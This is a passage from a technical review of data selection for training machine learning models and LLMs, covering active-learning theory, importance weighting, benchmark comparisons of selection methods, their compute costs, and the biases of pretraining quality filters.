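The probe is never perfect either, and if its boundary is tilted away from the teacher's, the samples it scores as hard may be far from the true boundary. For random inputs of this kind, a probe tilted by 10 degrees misclassifies 10/180 of them, or about 6 per cent. Sorscher and colleagues calculated that with such a probe and plenty of data, keeping less than 24 per cent of the pool brings no further improvement. At 20 degrees the limit is 46 per cent. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues more generally against aggressive pruning by scores, and estimates that it stops working when about 30 per cent of the data is kept.

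Most of this theory ignores the labels needed to train the probe. *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning* (Cui and Lu, 2026) counts them as part of the labelling budget. Some of the budget goes on random samples to train the probe, the probe selects the rest, and the final model trains on all the labelled samples. With too few random samples the probe selects badly, and with too many there is little budget left for the samples it selects. The best split lies in between, both in the theory and in a test on chest X-rays of pneumonia patients.

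Including the probe in the budget can also reverse the advice to keep easy samples when data are scarce. That advice assumes an accurate probe, which a developer with scarce data can't train. Easy samples are the ones far from the probe's boundary, and if that boundary is wrong, they do little to correct it. In Cui and Lu's small-data example, keeping hard samples was consistently better once training the probe counted against the budget. LLM developers rarely pay for labels, but they do pay for a warm-up run or a reference model, so they also have to split a budget between selecting data and training on it.

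A better selector doesn't always choose better samples. In *Towards a statistical theory of data selection under weak supervision*, Kolossov, Montanari and Tandon (2023) trained one selector on 1,472 labelled images and another on 14,720. The classifiers trained on the images they selected had about the same error. Training on some of the selected subsets also gave better results than training on the full set of 34,345 images, so the stronger kind of "less is more" does occur with real data.

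Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, extended the theory to cover wrong labels in the training data. They use three boundaries: the true boundary, the boundary of the "generator", which labels the data, and the selector's boundary. If ρ is the cosine of the angle between the generator's boundary and the true one, the generator mislabels a fraction arccos(ρ)/π of the inputs.

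When data are plentiful and the generator and selector are both excellent, keeping the hard samples is provably the best rule for any given amount of data kept. If the selector is excellent but the generator is poor, keeping the easy samples is best. A generator's mistakes cluster near the true boundary, so samples far from it mostly have correct labels.

Dohmatob and colleagues then simulated four cases, combining much or little data with good or poor labels. Training on a small set of hard samples beat training on everything only when there was a lot of data and the labels were good. In the other three cases, the full dataset was best. They found a similar change on ImageNet, using a model to label and select images. Keeping the easy images worked better when that model had trained on 160,000 images, and keeping the hard ones worked better when it had trained on 1.2 million.

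Dohmatob and colleagues are less convincing when they apply their analysis to LLMs. They collected published results for a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on mathematics problems and tested on the AIME, an American competition. Fine-tuning on 1,000 selected problems gave 56.7 per cent, against 53.3 per cent for the full pool of 59,000. The 2024 test has 30 questions, so the difference is one question. On the hardest questions, more data generally helped, with scores rising from 28.4 per cent after 1,000 examples to 64.9 per cent after a million. Dohmatob and colleagues explain this by treating the base model as a good generator for ordinary questions and a poor one for hard questions. That may be right, but the datasets behind the results on hard questions differ in quality as well as size, and 10,000 examples from one source beat 114,000 from another.

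*Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) found that models with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters learned best from high-likelihood reasoning examples, which are roughly the easy ones. Models with 7 and 8 billion parameters also improved faster on these at first, but over five passes through the data, low-likelihood examples gave better results on most tasks. The right difficulty therefore depends on model size and training length, and a rule tuned on a small model may be wrong for a large one.

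Sometimes a good subset exists and no selector can find it. Inane, Haghifam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Data Selection*, constructed problems with about as many rare groups as training samples. Only some of the groups appear in the test, and the training data seldom show which. Somebody who knew could keep a small set of samples and predict almost perfectly, but a selector has to guess. With n training samples and v separate validation samples, they proved that every combination of selector and learner fails on some problem, by an amount of order

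n / (n + v).

To make this error vanish, the validation set must be much larger than the training set, which defeats the purpose of selecting. This is a worst-case result, though, and the error it guarantees is tiny. For a selector that keeps a fifth of the data and has a validation set as large as the training set, the formula gives fewer than one mistake in 100,000 predictions.

Inane and colleagues suggest a more modest aim, which they call faithfulness. Training on a faithful subset produces nearly the same model as training on the full dataset. If the two models are close enough, they also perform similarly on rare groups and under any distribution shift. But this means the model trained on the subset cannot be much better than the one trained on the full dataset. On two small image datasets, their method for finding faithful subsets did about as well as existing selection methods.

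### The bias that selection creates

Training lowers the average loss on the training data. If the samples are drawn at random from the pool, that average is an unbiased estimate of the average loss over the whole pool. Selecting samples non-randomly biases the estimate, and Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) worked out when this bias does harm in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*.

Take an invented pool in which 90 per cent of the samples are news stories (type A), with a loss of 0.2 each, and 10 per cent are medical notes (type B), with a loss of 2.0. The average loss over the pool is

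0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.38.

A selector that samples in proportion to loss picks type B with probability 0.1 × 2.0 / 0.38, or about 53 per cent. The average loss on the selected data is then about 1.15, about three times the true average of 0.38, and the model trains as if medical notes made up half of the original data.

Importance weighting can undo this. If p is a type's share of the pool and q its share of the selected data, each sample gets the weight p/q:

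- type A: 0.90 / 0.47 ≈ 1.9
- type B: 0.10 / 0.53 ≈ 0.19

The weighted average has the right value because q × (p/q) = p. Farquhar and colleagues adjust the ratio slightly, since a sample leaves the pool once the selector has chosen it. For the m-th of M samples from a pool of N, where q is now the probability of choosing that individual sample, their weight is

1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1 / ((N − m + 1)q) − 1].

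When the pool is much larger than the selection, this is close to 1/(Nq), which is p/q again.

Reweighting the chosen samples can't correct for samples that the selector had no chance of choosing, and a selector that always takes the highest-scoring samples excludes most of the pool. Farquhar and colleagues suggest choosing at random some of the time, so that every sample has a non-zero probability of being chosen.

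The standard objection to importance weighting is that it adds noise, because a few heavily weighted samples can dominate the average. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is a common measure of this. By this measure, 1,000 selected samples with the weights above are worth about 580 random ones.

But that figure applies only when the weights are unrelated to the losses being averaged, and here they are inversely proportional. A type A sample contributes 1.9 × 0.2 = 0.38 to the weighted loss, and a type B sample contributes 0.19 × 2.0 = 0.38. Every sample gives exactly the pool's average, so the estimate has no noise. Farquhar and colleagues proved that this holds whenever samples are drawn in proportion to their loss.

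The advantage disappears when the scores are out of date. Suppose the model learns medical notes quickly and their loss falls to 0.2, but the selector still uses the old probabilities. The weighted losses become 0.38 for type A and 0.038 for type B. Their average is still correct, but they differ tenfold, whereas the unweighted losses would all be 0.2. Training also depends on gradients, and the sampling probabilities that minimise noise in the gradients differ from those that minimise noise in the loss.

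Correcting the bias does not always give a better model. In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, reweighting the samples improved linear regression but slightly worsened a neural network with about 80,000 parameters, even though it removed the bias and reduced the noise. They attribute this to two errors that had been cancelling out, since overfitting makes the training loss misleadingly low while selecting hard samples raises it. Kolossov and colleagues give another reason to leave the bias uncorrected. Hard samples often determine the parameters more precisely, and giving them less weight loses that benefit.

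Weighting the training examples matters most when the model can't represent the true rule exactly. For example, a straight line fitted to a curve can follow one part of it only by missing another, and the weights determine which part it misses. If the model can represent the true rule exactly and only the distribution of inputs has shifted, *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) shows that ordinary unweighted training is enough.

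Large networks can avoid the compromise by fitting every training sample. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) describes experiments with weight ratios of up to 256 to 1. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but after enough passes through the data most of the networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. Penalizing large parameters restored some of the effect. In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021), Xu, Ye and Ruan explain mathematically why this effect fades once a network can separate its training data. LLM pretraining usually repeats most text only a few times, so weights probably keep their influence there. This is less certain for a small fine-tuning set repeated many times.

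### When deployment differs from the pool

So far the goal has been to do well on the pool. If the mix of types in deployment is different, p in p/q should be each type's share in deployment, and the selected data may need more or less correction. The table shows the effective sample size of 1,000 training samples for different deployment mixes, meaning how many perfectly matched samples they are worth.

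| Share of type B in deployment | Weights on selected data (A, B) | Worth of 1,000 selected samples | Worth of 1,000 random samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.09, 0.02 | 480 | 920 |
| 10% (same as the pool) | 1.90, 0.19 | 580 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 1.06, 0.95 | 1,000 | 360 |
| 90% | 0.21, 1.71 | 640 | 120 |

If half of the deployment data are medical notes, the unweighted selection happens to have nearly the right mix, and the random sample has far too few notes. If 99 per cent are news stories, half of the selected samples are text the model will hardly ever see. The break-even point is about 26 per cent medical notes. Selection can help under any shift by removing garbled text or wrong labels, but changing the mix helps only when the deployment data shift towards the kind of text the selector over-represented.

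Selecting high-loss examples therefore relies on deployment containing more of what the model currently predicts poorly, while matching a target set relies on deployment resembling that set. *Disentangling the Roles of Representation and Selection in Data Pruning* (2025) predicts that selecting high-loss examples will work better for unfamiliar data, but does not test this.

Even a developer who knows the deployment mix exactly may do best to leave something out. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) considers a learner that meets situation k with probability p_k in deployment and πₖ in training. With D training samples, the best training mix minimises

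Σ p_k (1 − πₖ)^D,

where (1 − πₖ)^D is the chance that situation k never comes up in training. Imagine ten common situations, each making up 9.9 per cent of deployment, and a rare one making up the remaining 1 per cent. The formula gives the rare situation no training samples at all until the budget reaches 23, because below that another sample of something common is worth more. This is sensible if the 1 per cent figure is right. If the rare situation later becomes common, the model will have had no training in it.

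The direction of a distribution shift can matter even without data selection. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2021) showed, using images of handwritten eights and nines, that changing the test distribution could make the error lower or higher than when the training and test distributions matched perfectly. Images that were common in the helpful test distributions were rare in the harmful ones.

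*Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) shows that, for some problems involving true-or-false functions, a learner does better when its training mix differs from the test mix, even when the learning method is the best efficient one for each training distribution. So p/q makes the training objective match deployment, but it may not give the best mix to learn from.

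### Differences nobody measured

All of these corrections require knowing how the training data differs from the deployment data. In the running example, suppose half of the medical notes come from family doctors, with a loss of 1.0, and half from surgeons, with a loss of 3.0. The developer knows only that the average loss on the notes is 2.0. The developer then deploys the model at a hospital where half the text is news and half is surgeons' notes. Reweighting by type predicts a loss of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.1, but the actual loss is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 3.0 = 1.6.

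This is omitted-variable bias. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) argue in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* that language models are especially prone to it. Some relevant facts, such as who wrote a text, may not be in the text. Others are in the text but get lost when a model turns it into numbers, and the weights can use only those numbers.

They tested this with MATH, a set of competition problems, and MATH-Perturb, which contains altered versions of such problems. They used the usual corrections for shift to estimate how well the language model GPT-4.1 would do on the altered problems. The estimates were too high, and the error was larger when the alterations changed a problem's logic than when they changed only surface details such as the numbers. With most of the smaller models used to compute the corrections, they detected almost no difference between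 the original problems and those with changed logic, so the weights could correct little.

Lin and colleagues add a margin for whatever the weights miss:

worst-case loss = adjusted loss + ρ C_Y C_D σ ν.

Here σ measures how poorly the known variables predict the loss, and ν grows as the weights become more uneven. Both can be calculated from the data. C_Y and C_D describe how much the missing variables would improve the loss prediction and change the weights, and ρ (not the ρ of Dohmatob and colleagues) describes how strongly those two effects are correlated. These three have to be guessed, for example by hiding a known variable and seeing how much difference that makes.

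Training models to minimise this worst-case loss improved their performance under shift. The gains were largest when the assumed strength of the missing variables (the product ρ C_Y C_D) was about 0.8 on a dataset of emotional language and about 0.06 on one of hate speech, and they declined at higher values. Without labelled data from deployment, a developer has no direct way of finding the best setting, which differed more than tenfold between these two fairly ordinary datasets.

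## Does active selection beat random sampling in practice?

On large pools, most selectors do worse than random sampling. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested seven selectors on instruction data in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*. The full pool held 5.8 million examples from the public datasets behind TÜLU 2, an open chat model, and Open Orca supplied 71 per cent of them.

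In one experiment, each selector chose 10,000 examples for each of seven tests, and Llama 2 7B (seven billion parameters) trained on each set for two passes. The selectors chose from the full pool in one version of this experiment and from a random 200,000 of its examples in the other. In another experiment, each selector chose a single set of 326,000 examples from the full pool for all seven tests. The table shows average scores.

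| Selector | 10,000 from 200,000 | 10,000 from 5.8 million | 326,000 from 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, in the pool's own proportions | 40.9 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Random, equal shares from each source | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| Highest loss | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Middling loss | 39.4 | 38.9 | 41.3 |
| Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| Text encoder NV-Embed | 42.7 | 41.6 | 45.3 |
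| Text encoder GTR | 42.1 | 46.4 | 48.0 |
| LESS | 44.2 | not run | not run |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |

IFD compares how well a model predicts a response with and without the instruction, and favours examples where the instruction helps least. The two text encoders pick examples that resemble a target set, which here had 8 to 500 examples per test. Ivison and colleagues could not run LESS, the gradient method, on the large pool because it needed too much compute.

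The winner, RDS+, is simple. It runs each example through a language model and takes the hidden state hᵢ, the list of numbers that the last layer produces at token i. It then averages these with more weight on later tokens:

embedding = Σ i hᵢ / Σ i.

Later tokens get more weight because each hidden state reflects only the text up to that point. RDS+ compares each candidate's embedding with that of every target example by cosine similarity. It then cycles through the target examples, selecting the closest remaining candidate for each. When it selects for several tests, it also cycles through the tests.

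RDS+ works much better when it takes turns between tests to select examples. When Ivison and colleagues instead averaged each example's scores across the tests, RDS+ dropped from 50.9 to 47.9, barely above the better random baseline. Similarity scores were higher for the maths test than for the chat test, so averaging would have favoured maths.

RDS+ scores the pool once, before training, so it is not active learning in the strict sense. It also doesn't need the model that will be trained on the data. In a test with eight different trained models, a selector with 1.5 billion parameters gave an average score of 61.9, compared with 63.0 for the best selector tried.

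RDS+ had a smaller lead on a second pool of 4.8 million examples. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.1 after training on 939,000 examples chosen by RDS+ and 74.7 after training on a random set with equal shares from each source. The random set beat most of the selection algorithms and the hand-curated TÜLU 3 mixture, which scored 73.3.

### Why small pools looked better

Earlier studies typically chose about 10,000 examples from 100,000 to 200,000, or the top 5 to 10 per cent, whereas choosing 10,000 from 5.8 million takes only the top 0.17 per cent. Choosing more selectively helps if the score tracks usefulness. RDS+ raised the result on GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, from 20.9 to 33.9 when it had the larger pool to search. But if the score also rewards something irrelevant, the top of a huge pool may consist almost entirely of examples that scored well for that reason.

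Ivison and colleagues found that the high-loss rule tended to select examples from FLAN, a collection of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions, while IFD tended to select examples from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. With 326,000 examples, IFD had the best chat score of any selector in the table, 57.4, but it scored 17.0 on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, compared with 87.9 for random sampling with equal shares.

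Small-pool studies also tend to use a weaker comparison. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, Han and Huang (2026) kept 10 per cent of two instruction datasets and mainly compared the results with training on the full datasets. All five selectors they tested beat full-dataset training when an LLM judged the answers. The benefit may therefore come from training on less data, which a comparison with a random 10 per cent would test.

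In a medical test that kept 30 per cent of the data, the selector beat random sampling in all six comparisons, by between 2.5 and 20 points, although training on the full dataset gave the best result in three of the six. This is a good result for selection on a small pool, but gaps that wide should be checked against several random draws.

In the DataFlex experiments of Liang and colleagues, the measured benefit of selecting data depended heavily on the baseline. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on a pool of 100,000 examples and tested it on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. The best method, which reweights samples according to their loss, scored 45.3 per cent, compared with 31.9 for the full dataset and 43.1 for random sampling. It therefore beat the full dataset by 13.4 points but random sampling by only 2.2.

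NEAR and TSDS, which choose the data before training, both scored about 34.5 per cent on the same model, more than eight points below random sampling. Liang and colleagues attribute the low scores to the methods' inability to adapt as the model changes, but random sampling can't adapt either, so the two methods must have some other fault.

### Where selection did win

The DataFlex results favour selection more clearly on a second model, Mistral-7B. An online version of LESS, which recomputes its gradients during training, reached 45.2 per cent on MMLU, compared with 39.3 for random sampling and 39.4 for the full dataset. The target set came from MMLU's own validation questions, and the advantage didn't carry over reliably to six other tests, where LESS beat random sampling on three, lost on two and tied on one. Each result comes from a single run.

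The larger gains come from Lin, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, who selected 15,000 examples from a pool of 600,000, or 2.5 per cent. LEAD sorts the pool into clusters by difficulty and then by type of task. In each round, a bandit algorithm, which tries several options and shifts towards those that pay off, picks a difficulty cluster. From that cluster, LEAD takes the samples with the highest smoothed loss:

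Uₜ(x) = (1 − b) × [L(x) + predicted change in L(x)] + b × Uₜ₋₁(x).

Here L(x) is the loss already computed during training, and b sets the weight of the previous score. The smoothing prevents one noisy loss from determining what to train on next.

Lin and colleagues report improvements of 6.1 to 10.8 points and discuss them as gains over the full dataset. The scores for the individual tests show that both figures are gains over random sampling. Recalculated from those scores, LEAD's average advantages in points are:

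| Model | Over random | Over the full pool | Over random, without TyDiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1 | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 10.7 | 5.9 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 7B | 6.1 | 5.3 | 3.9 |

More than half of each gain over random sampling comes from TyDiQA, a multilingual question-answering test. None of the eight sources in the pool is a dataset of this kind, so some of that gain may reflect the way the model phrases its answers. Without TyDiQA, about four points of gain remain, nearly all in maths and programming. On MMLU the gain was about one point or less.

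Lin and colleagues' ablations of LEAD, which remove one component at a time, help explain where the gain comes from. On Llama 3.1 8B, random sampling averaged 57.6. Keeping the clusters and the bandit but choosing examples at random within each cluster raised the average to 63.4, and the full method reached 66.6. Most of the improvement therefore came from choosing which kinds of example to use, and a smaller part came from ranking individual examples.

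Another of their tests isolates the effect of repeating the selection during training. They scored the pool by ordinary loss and compared choosing all the data in one round with choosing it over several. Repeated selection scored 1.2 points higher. The ranking changed during training, and by the later rounds only 67 per cent of the original top 15,000 samples were still in the top 15,000. But replacing a third of the selection produced a fairly small improvement.

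### Selection in pretraining

In *How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs*, Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues (2026) compared 22 ways of choosing pretraining text from C4, a cleaned web crawl of 184 billion tokens. They trained T5 models, an older design, with 60 million and 800 million parameters. Every run lasted 524 billion tokens, so a model restricted to a tenth of C4 went through that tenth about 28 times.

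The paper's best method, Ask-LLM, prompts an existing LLM to judge whether a passage would be informative for pretraining and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. The paper reports results as an effective model size, the size at which an ordinary T5 trained on all of C4 would do equally well. With a tenth of the data, the 800-million-parameter model performed like a 1.5-billion-parameter model when Ask-LLM chose the text, and like a 713-million-parameter model when the text was random.

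The gains in test scores were more modest. After instruction tuning, the Ask-LLM model scored 44.2 per cent on MMLU, compared with 41.8 for the model trained on randomly sampled data. On a group of question-answering tests, the Ask-LLM model scored 78.2 and the random-sampling model 71.5. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, random sampling was ahead by 0.2 points.

Several methods that use less compute did much worse than random sampling. One kept the text that a small language model predicted best, and this method's effective size was only 301 million parameters. Ivison and colleagues kept the examples with the highest loss, which also did worse than random sampling. Loss alone is a poor guide at either extreme because very predictable text is often repetitive, and very unpredictable text is often junk or comes from one odd source.

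Ask-LLM is not active either, because its scores don't depend on the model being trained. It is in effect an elaborate quality filter, and it risks discarding useful text. Google has used a variant of this one-off scoring to reweight the pretraining data of its Gemma 3 models.

Adjusting the proportions of whole sources gave a less certain benefit in the DataFlex experiments. Liang and colleagues pretrained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens from seven sources. Their baseline used the sources' natural proportions, which amounts to random sampling. They compared it with DoReMi, which sets the proportions in advance using small models, and ODM, which adjusts them during training. The MMLU scores ranged from 25.5 to 26.0 per cent, so close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing that they are almost useless for comparing the methods. Average loss was 3.58 for the baseline,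 3.56 with DoReMi and 3.43 with ODM. But in a shorter run on 6 billion tokens, ODM's loss was slightly higher than the baseline's.

### When labels cost money

Google's system for recognising unsafe advertisements has a better reason to use active learning. In the loop that Krause and Chang describe, an LLM labels a pool of ads, human experts relabel the confusing ones, and the team fine-tunes on the experts' labels and repeats. To find the confusing ads, software groups similar ads into clusters and looks for places where ads labelled unsafe overlap with ads labelled safe. The rounds end when the model's agreement with the experts stops improving, which took between 250 and 450 expert labels instead of 100,000 crowdsourced ones. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

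κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The correction matters when unsafe ads are rare. If one ad in 100 is unsafe, a model that calls every ad safe agrees with the experts 99 per cent of the time, but its kappa is zero. The model with 3.25 billion parameters had a kappa 55 to 65 per cent higher after training on the experts' labels than after training on the crowdsourced labels. The experts' labels were also more accurate, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from choosing examples actively rather than at random.

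Still, selection makes far more economic sense here than it does for web text. If an expert label costs a dollar, replacing 100,000 labels with 450 saves more than $99,000, which would pay for a great deal of scoring. Web text needs no labelling, because the next tokens are already in the text, so selection can only save computing power, and scoring uses up some of what it saves.

Advertising policies also change. A new rule makes some old labels wrong, and a random sample would contain few of the affected ads. Looking where a model's labels conflict is a sensible way to find them, and a few hundred new labels are affordable each time the policy changes. Active selection also suits this task because a yes-or-no policy has a boundary that experts can clarify with well-chosen examples, while general text prediction has no single boundary of that kind.

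### Paying for the selector

Ivison and colleagues estimate the computing cost of selection with simple formulas. Let N be the number of model parameters, P the number of examples in the pool and D the number selected, and assume 2,048 tokens per example. Two passes of training then cost

2 × 2,048 × 6ND

arithmetic operations. Scoring the pool adds 2 × 2,048 × 2NP for RDS+ and 3 × 2,048 × 6NP for LESS, which computes gradients at three saved points.

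By the formulas, scoring a pool with RDS+ takes as much compute as training on a third as many examples. For the 5.8-million pool, that equals training on 1.9 million examples, however few the developer then selects. Scoring it with LESS would take as much compute as training on 8.7 million examples, more than the whole pool. The RDS+ formula appears to count two readings of each example where one should be enough, so the actual compute may be half as large.

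A developer who wants only 10,000 examples would therefore use almost 200 times as much compute on RDS+ scoring as on training. It would be better to use that compute to train on a larger random sample. Ivison and colleagues found that RDS+ became worthwhile at about 326,000 selected examples. At that point it matched the score from training on all 5.8 million, and scoring and training together took as much compute as training on about 2.3 million. With more than a million selected examples, it beat training on the full dataset.

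Ask-LLM also saves little compute at first. Scoring C4 with one of the larger T5 models took 42 per cent as much compute as training the 800-million-parameter model. Sachdeva and colleagues estimate that the selected data shortened training by 44 per cent without reducing performance, so the first run saved about 2 per cent overall. Reusing the scores to train a second model could save the full 44 per cent.

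An active selector's scores depend on one model at one moment, so the computing time they take can't be spread over many training runs. LEAD avoids repeated scoring by reusing losses that training already produces. It needed 10.3 hours of scoring at the start, while IFD needed 98 hours for a single round. Methods that change the mixture of sources also vary widely in the computing time they add. In the 30-billion-token DataFlex run, ODM used 2 per cent more than the baseline, and DoReMi, which has to train two smaller models first, used 79 per cent more.

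### Samples the model never learns

The other recurring failure, which predates LLMs, is selecting examples that the model cannot learn. In 2021, Karamcheti and colleagues studied active learning for visual question answering, where a model answers questions about pictures. Across five models and four datasets, a range of active learning methods failed to beat random sampling. The methods tended to select "collective outliers", groups of questions that the models could not learn to answer, such as those that required reading text in the picture or outside knowledge. Active learning worked better once the researchers removed these questions from the pool.

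The problem of selecting unlearnable samples gets worse as the model learns. Suppose that 5 per cent of a pool is unlearnable and the selector always trains on the 10 per cent of the pool with the highest loss. Once the model has learned everything else, half of every selection is unlearnable. With random sampling, the share would stay at 5 per cent on average.

Han and Huang found a related pattern in instruction data. They ranked examples by difficulty, measured with IFD, and by how much each one helped a model with related tasks when included in the prompt. Over the whole ranking, harder examples were somewhat more helpful, with correlations of 0.39 and 0.26 on the two datasets (although their abstract calls the relationship negative). But the hardest tenth and the most helpful tenth shared only 10 and 14 per cent of their examples, and two random tenths would share 10 per cent. Moderate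 difficulty may be a sign that an example is helpful, but extreme difficulty is almost no use for selection.

LEAD's experiments gave a similar result. When Lin and colleagues kept its clusters but ranked the samples inside them by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, the average fell to 59.6, compared with 63.4 for choosing at random from the same clusters. In DataFlex, however, selecting by high loss did about as well as random sampling on both main models. The damage probably depends on how many unlearnable samples the pool contains and how strongly the selector favours the extremes.

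### What to hold fixed

A fair test gives the selector and the random baseline the same pool and the same number of training tokens. Matching the number of examples instead would give more tokens to a method that prefers long responses. The random baseline also needs several draws, because the choice of random sample can change the result as much as the selector does. Ivison and colleagues averaged three random runs but ran each selector only once.

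The kind of random sampling also matters. In the 326,000-example test, sampling equally from every source scored three points higher than sampling in proportion to each source's share of the pool. A selector that beats only proportional sampling may have done nothing more than balance the sources, which requires no scoring. LEAD's random choice within clusters is a useful control for the same reason.

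Researchers comparing methods should use the same training settings for all of them, or tune the settings for each method with equal effort. In the 30-billion-token mixing experiment, Liang and colleagues used a peak learning rate of 0.00025 for the baseline, 0.00015 for ODM and 0.0005 for the final DoReMi model. Some of the difference in loss could come from these learning rates. The rates were equal in the 6-billion-token run, where ODM did not improve the overall loss.

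The computing budget should include scoring, warm-up runs and any auxiliary models, with a separate figure for the compute used when several models share the scores. If people supply labels, the actively selected and randomly sampled examples should get labels of the same quality.

Giving every method the same information is harder, because RDS+ and LESS select data using examples from the target test and random sampling does not. Researchers can at least compare such methods with a basic similarity search that uses the same examples. They should also choose between versions of a selector on tests left out of the final comparison. Ivison and colleagues chose the final version of RDS+ by its average score on the same seven tests they then used to compare it with other methods. This probably had little effect on the comparison, since three of the four rejected versions also beat LESS.

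## What is lost when low-scoring text is discarded?

Developers of large models usually choose pretraining text with a fixed quality filter. Because the model never trains on the rejected text, later training can't reveal that the filter was wrong to reject it.

### Building a quality filter

The developer starts with a small set of good text, such as Wikipedia articles, and an equal number of random web pages. An embedding model turns each document into a list of numbers, and the developer trains a simple classifier on these lists to tell the two groups apart. The classifier then scores every page in the pool from 0 to 1, estimating how likely the page is to come from the good set. The developer keeps the highest-scoring fraction.

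In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) built filters of this kind for RedPajama-V2, a web dataset of 32 trillion tokens. They tried five good sets, including OpenOrca (instructions with answers written by a chatbot) and KnowledgePile (text on specialised subjects). For each filter, they trained models with 350 million parameters on smaller and smaller fractions of the highest-scoring text, always keeping enough that no text was repeated in training. They tested the models on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

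Stricter filtering generally raised the scores, although a filter built from mathematical web pages did worse when it became too strict. Surprisingly, for four of the five good sets, the models' loss on the good set itself fell at first as the filter became stricter and then rose again. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the good set worse than a model trained on unfiltered text. The scores and the loss improved together only when ARC-Easy itself was the good set.

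The explanation lies in what the classifier learns. An ideal classifier's score is

s(x) = p_good(x) / [p_good(x) + p_web(x)],

where p_good(x) and p_web(x) are the probabilities of finding document x in the good set and on the web. Ranking pages by this score is the same as ranking them by the ratio p_good / p_web, so a page scores highest if it is common in the good set and rare on the web. An invented example shows the effect:

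| Kind of page | Share of good set | Share of web | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science explanations | 10% | 0.5% | 20 |
| Everyday questions and answers | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| Everything else | 30% | 69.5% | 0.4 |

If the developer keeps only the top 0.5 per cent of the web, the model trains only on science explanations. It should do well on science questions, but its loss on the good set rises because most of that set is everyday questions and answers, which are missing from the training data. Keeping the top 30.5 per cent would restore the everyday text.

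Nait Saada and colleagues call this implicit filtering of the good set. They checked it by sorting KnowledgePile into ten bands by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, the models' loss kept falling on the top band but rose sharply on the bottom band. Fine-tuning a larger model on the top band improved its ARC-Easy score, but fine-tuning it on all of KnowledgePile did not. A rival method that tries to reproduce the mix of text in the good set gave a lower loss on OpenOrca than the quality filter did, but worse benchmark scores.

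They also report that filtered text can be better training data than the good set. They took the top 20 per cent of the web according to the OpenOrca filter, used it as a new good set, and built a second filter from it. A model trained on the second filter's top 1 per cent reached 53.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 50.1 per cent for a model trained on the new good set. But the new good set was itself loosely filtered web text, so the result may show only that a stricter filter works better, and it doesn't show that filtered web pages are better training data than carefully written text.

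If a filter ranks text by general quality, a model trained on high-scoring text might be expected to predict low-scoring text well too. In another experiment, Nait Saada and colleagues made "dirty" data by shuffling the words in some documents. Models trained on cleaner mixtures usually predicted a dirtier mixture better than models trained on that mixture did. The researchers found no such pattern when they divided the web into separate bands by filter score. Training on a middling band gave a lower loss on the top 5 per cent than training on the top 5 per cent itself, and a lower loss on the bottom 30 per cent than training on the bottom 30 per cent. They suggest that the middling band may be more diverse, and they advise using filters to remove bad text in bulk rather than to search for a tiny "golden" subset.

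### Educational or Wikipedia-style

A filter can also favor a superficial feature of its good set, such as length. Nait Saada and colleagues trained a classifier with OpenOrca as the good set. OpenOrca's documents are shorter than typical web pages, and the classifier gave short documents higher scores.

FineWeb-Edu, a popular pretraining dataset, consists of web pages selected by a filter that is supposed to measure educational value directly. An LLM graded a sample of pages from 0 to 5, and a much smaller classifier learned to imitate the grades. Developers commonly keep pages that score at least 3.

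Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested this filter and two similar ones on 100,000 web pages. They had an LLM rewrite each page in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information and change only the presentation. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the other two filters' averages rose by about 0.4. Depending on the filter, between 5 and 7 per cent of pages moved from a score of 2 or lower to a pass.

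Some of that increase in scores may be deserved, because a rewrite by a capable LLM probably removes clutter and explains things more clearly, though Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz accept that the rewriting also introduced some errors. But a filter that measured only educational content should hardly react to a change in presentation, and the scores rose in all 26 subject areas they examined.

Part of the problem is the LLM that supplied the original grades. Three students graded 100 documents by the same written criteria, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the LLM's. This gap is probably larger than usual, because these were the documents whose scores had changed most after rewriting.

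### The text that disappears

A filter that rewards an encyclopaedic style tends to discard informal writing. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran an automatic detector over 12 pretraining datasets to measure how much African American Language (AAL) they contain. AAL is a variety of English with its own grammatical rules. For example, "he be driving" means that he drives habitually. The detector classified 0.18 per cent of documents as AAL in RedPajama-V2, which is lightly filtered. The figure was about 0.03 per cent for FineWeb and 0.0009 per cent (one document in 110,000) for FineWeb-Edu, its educational counterpart.

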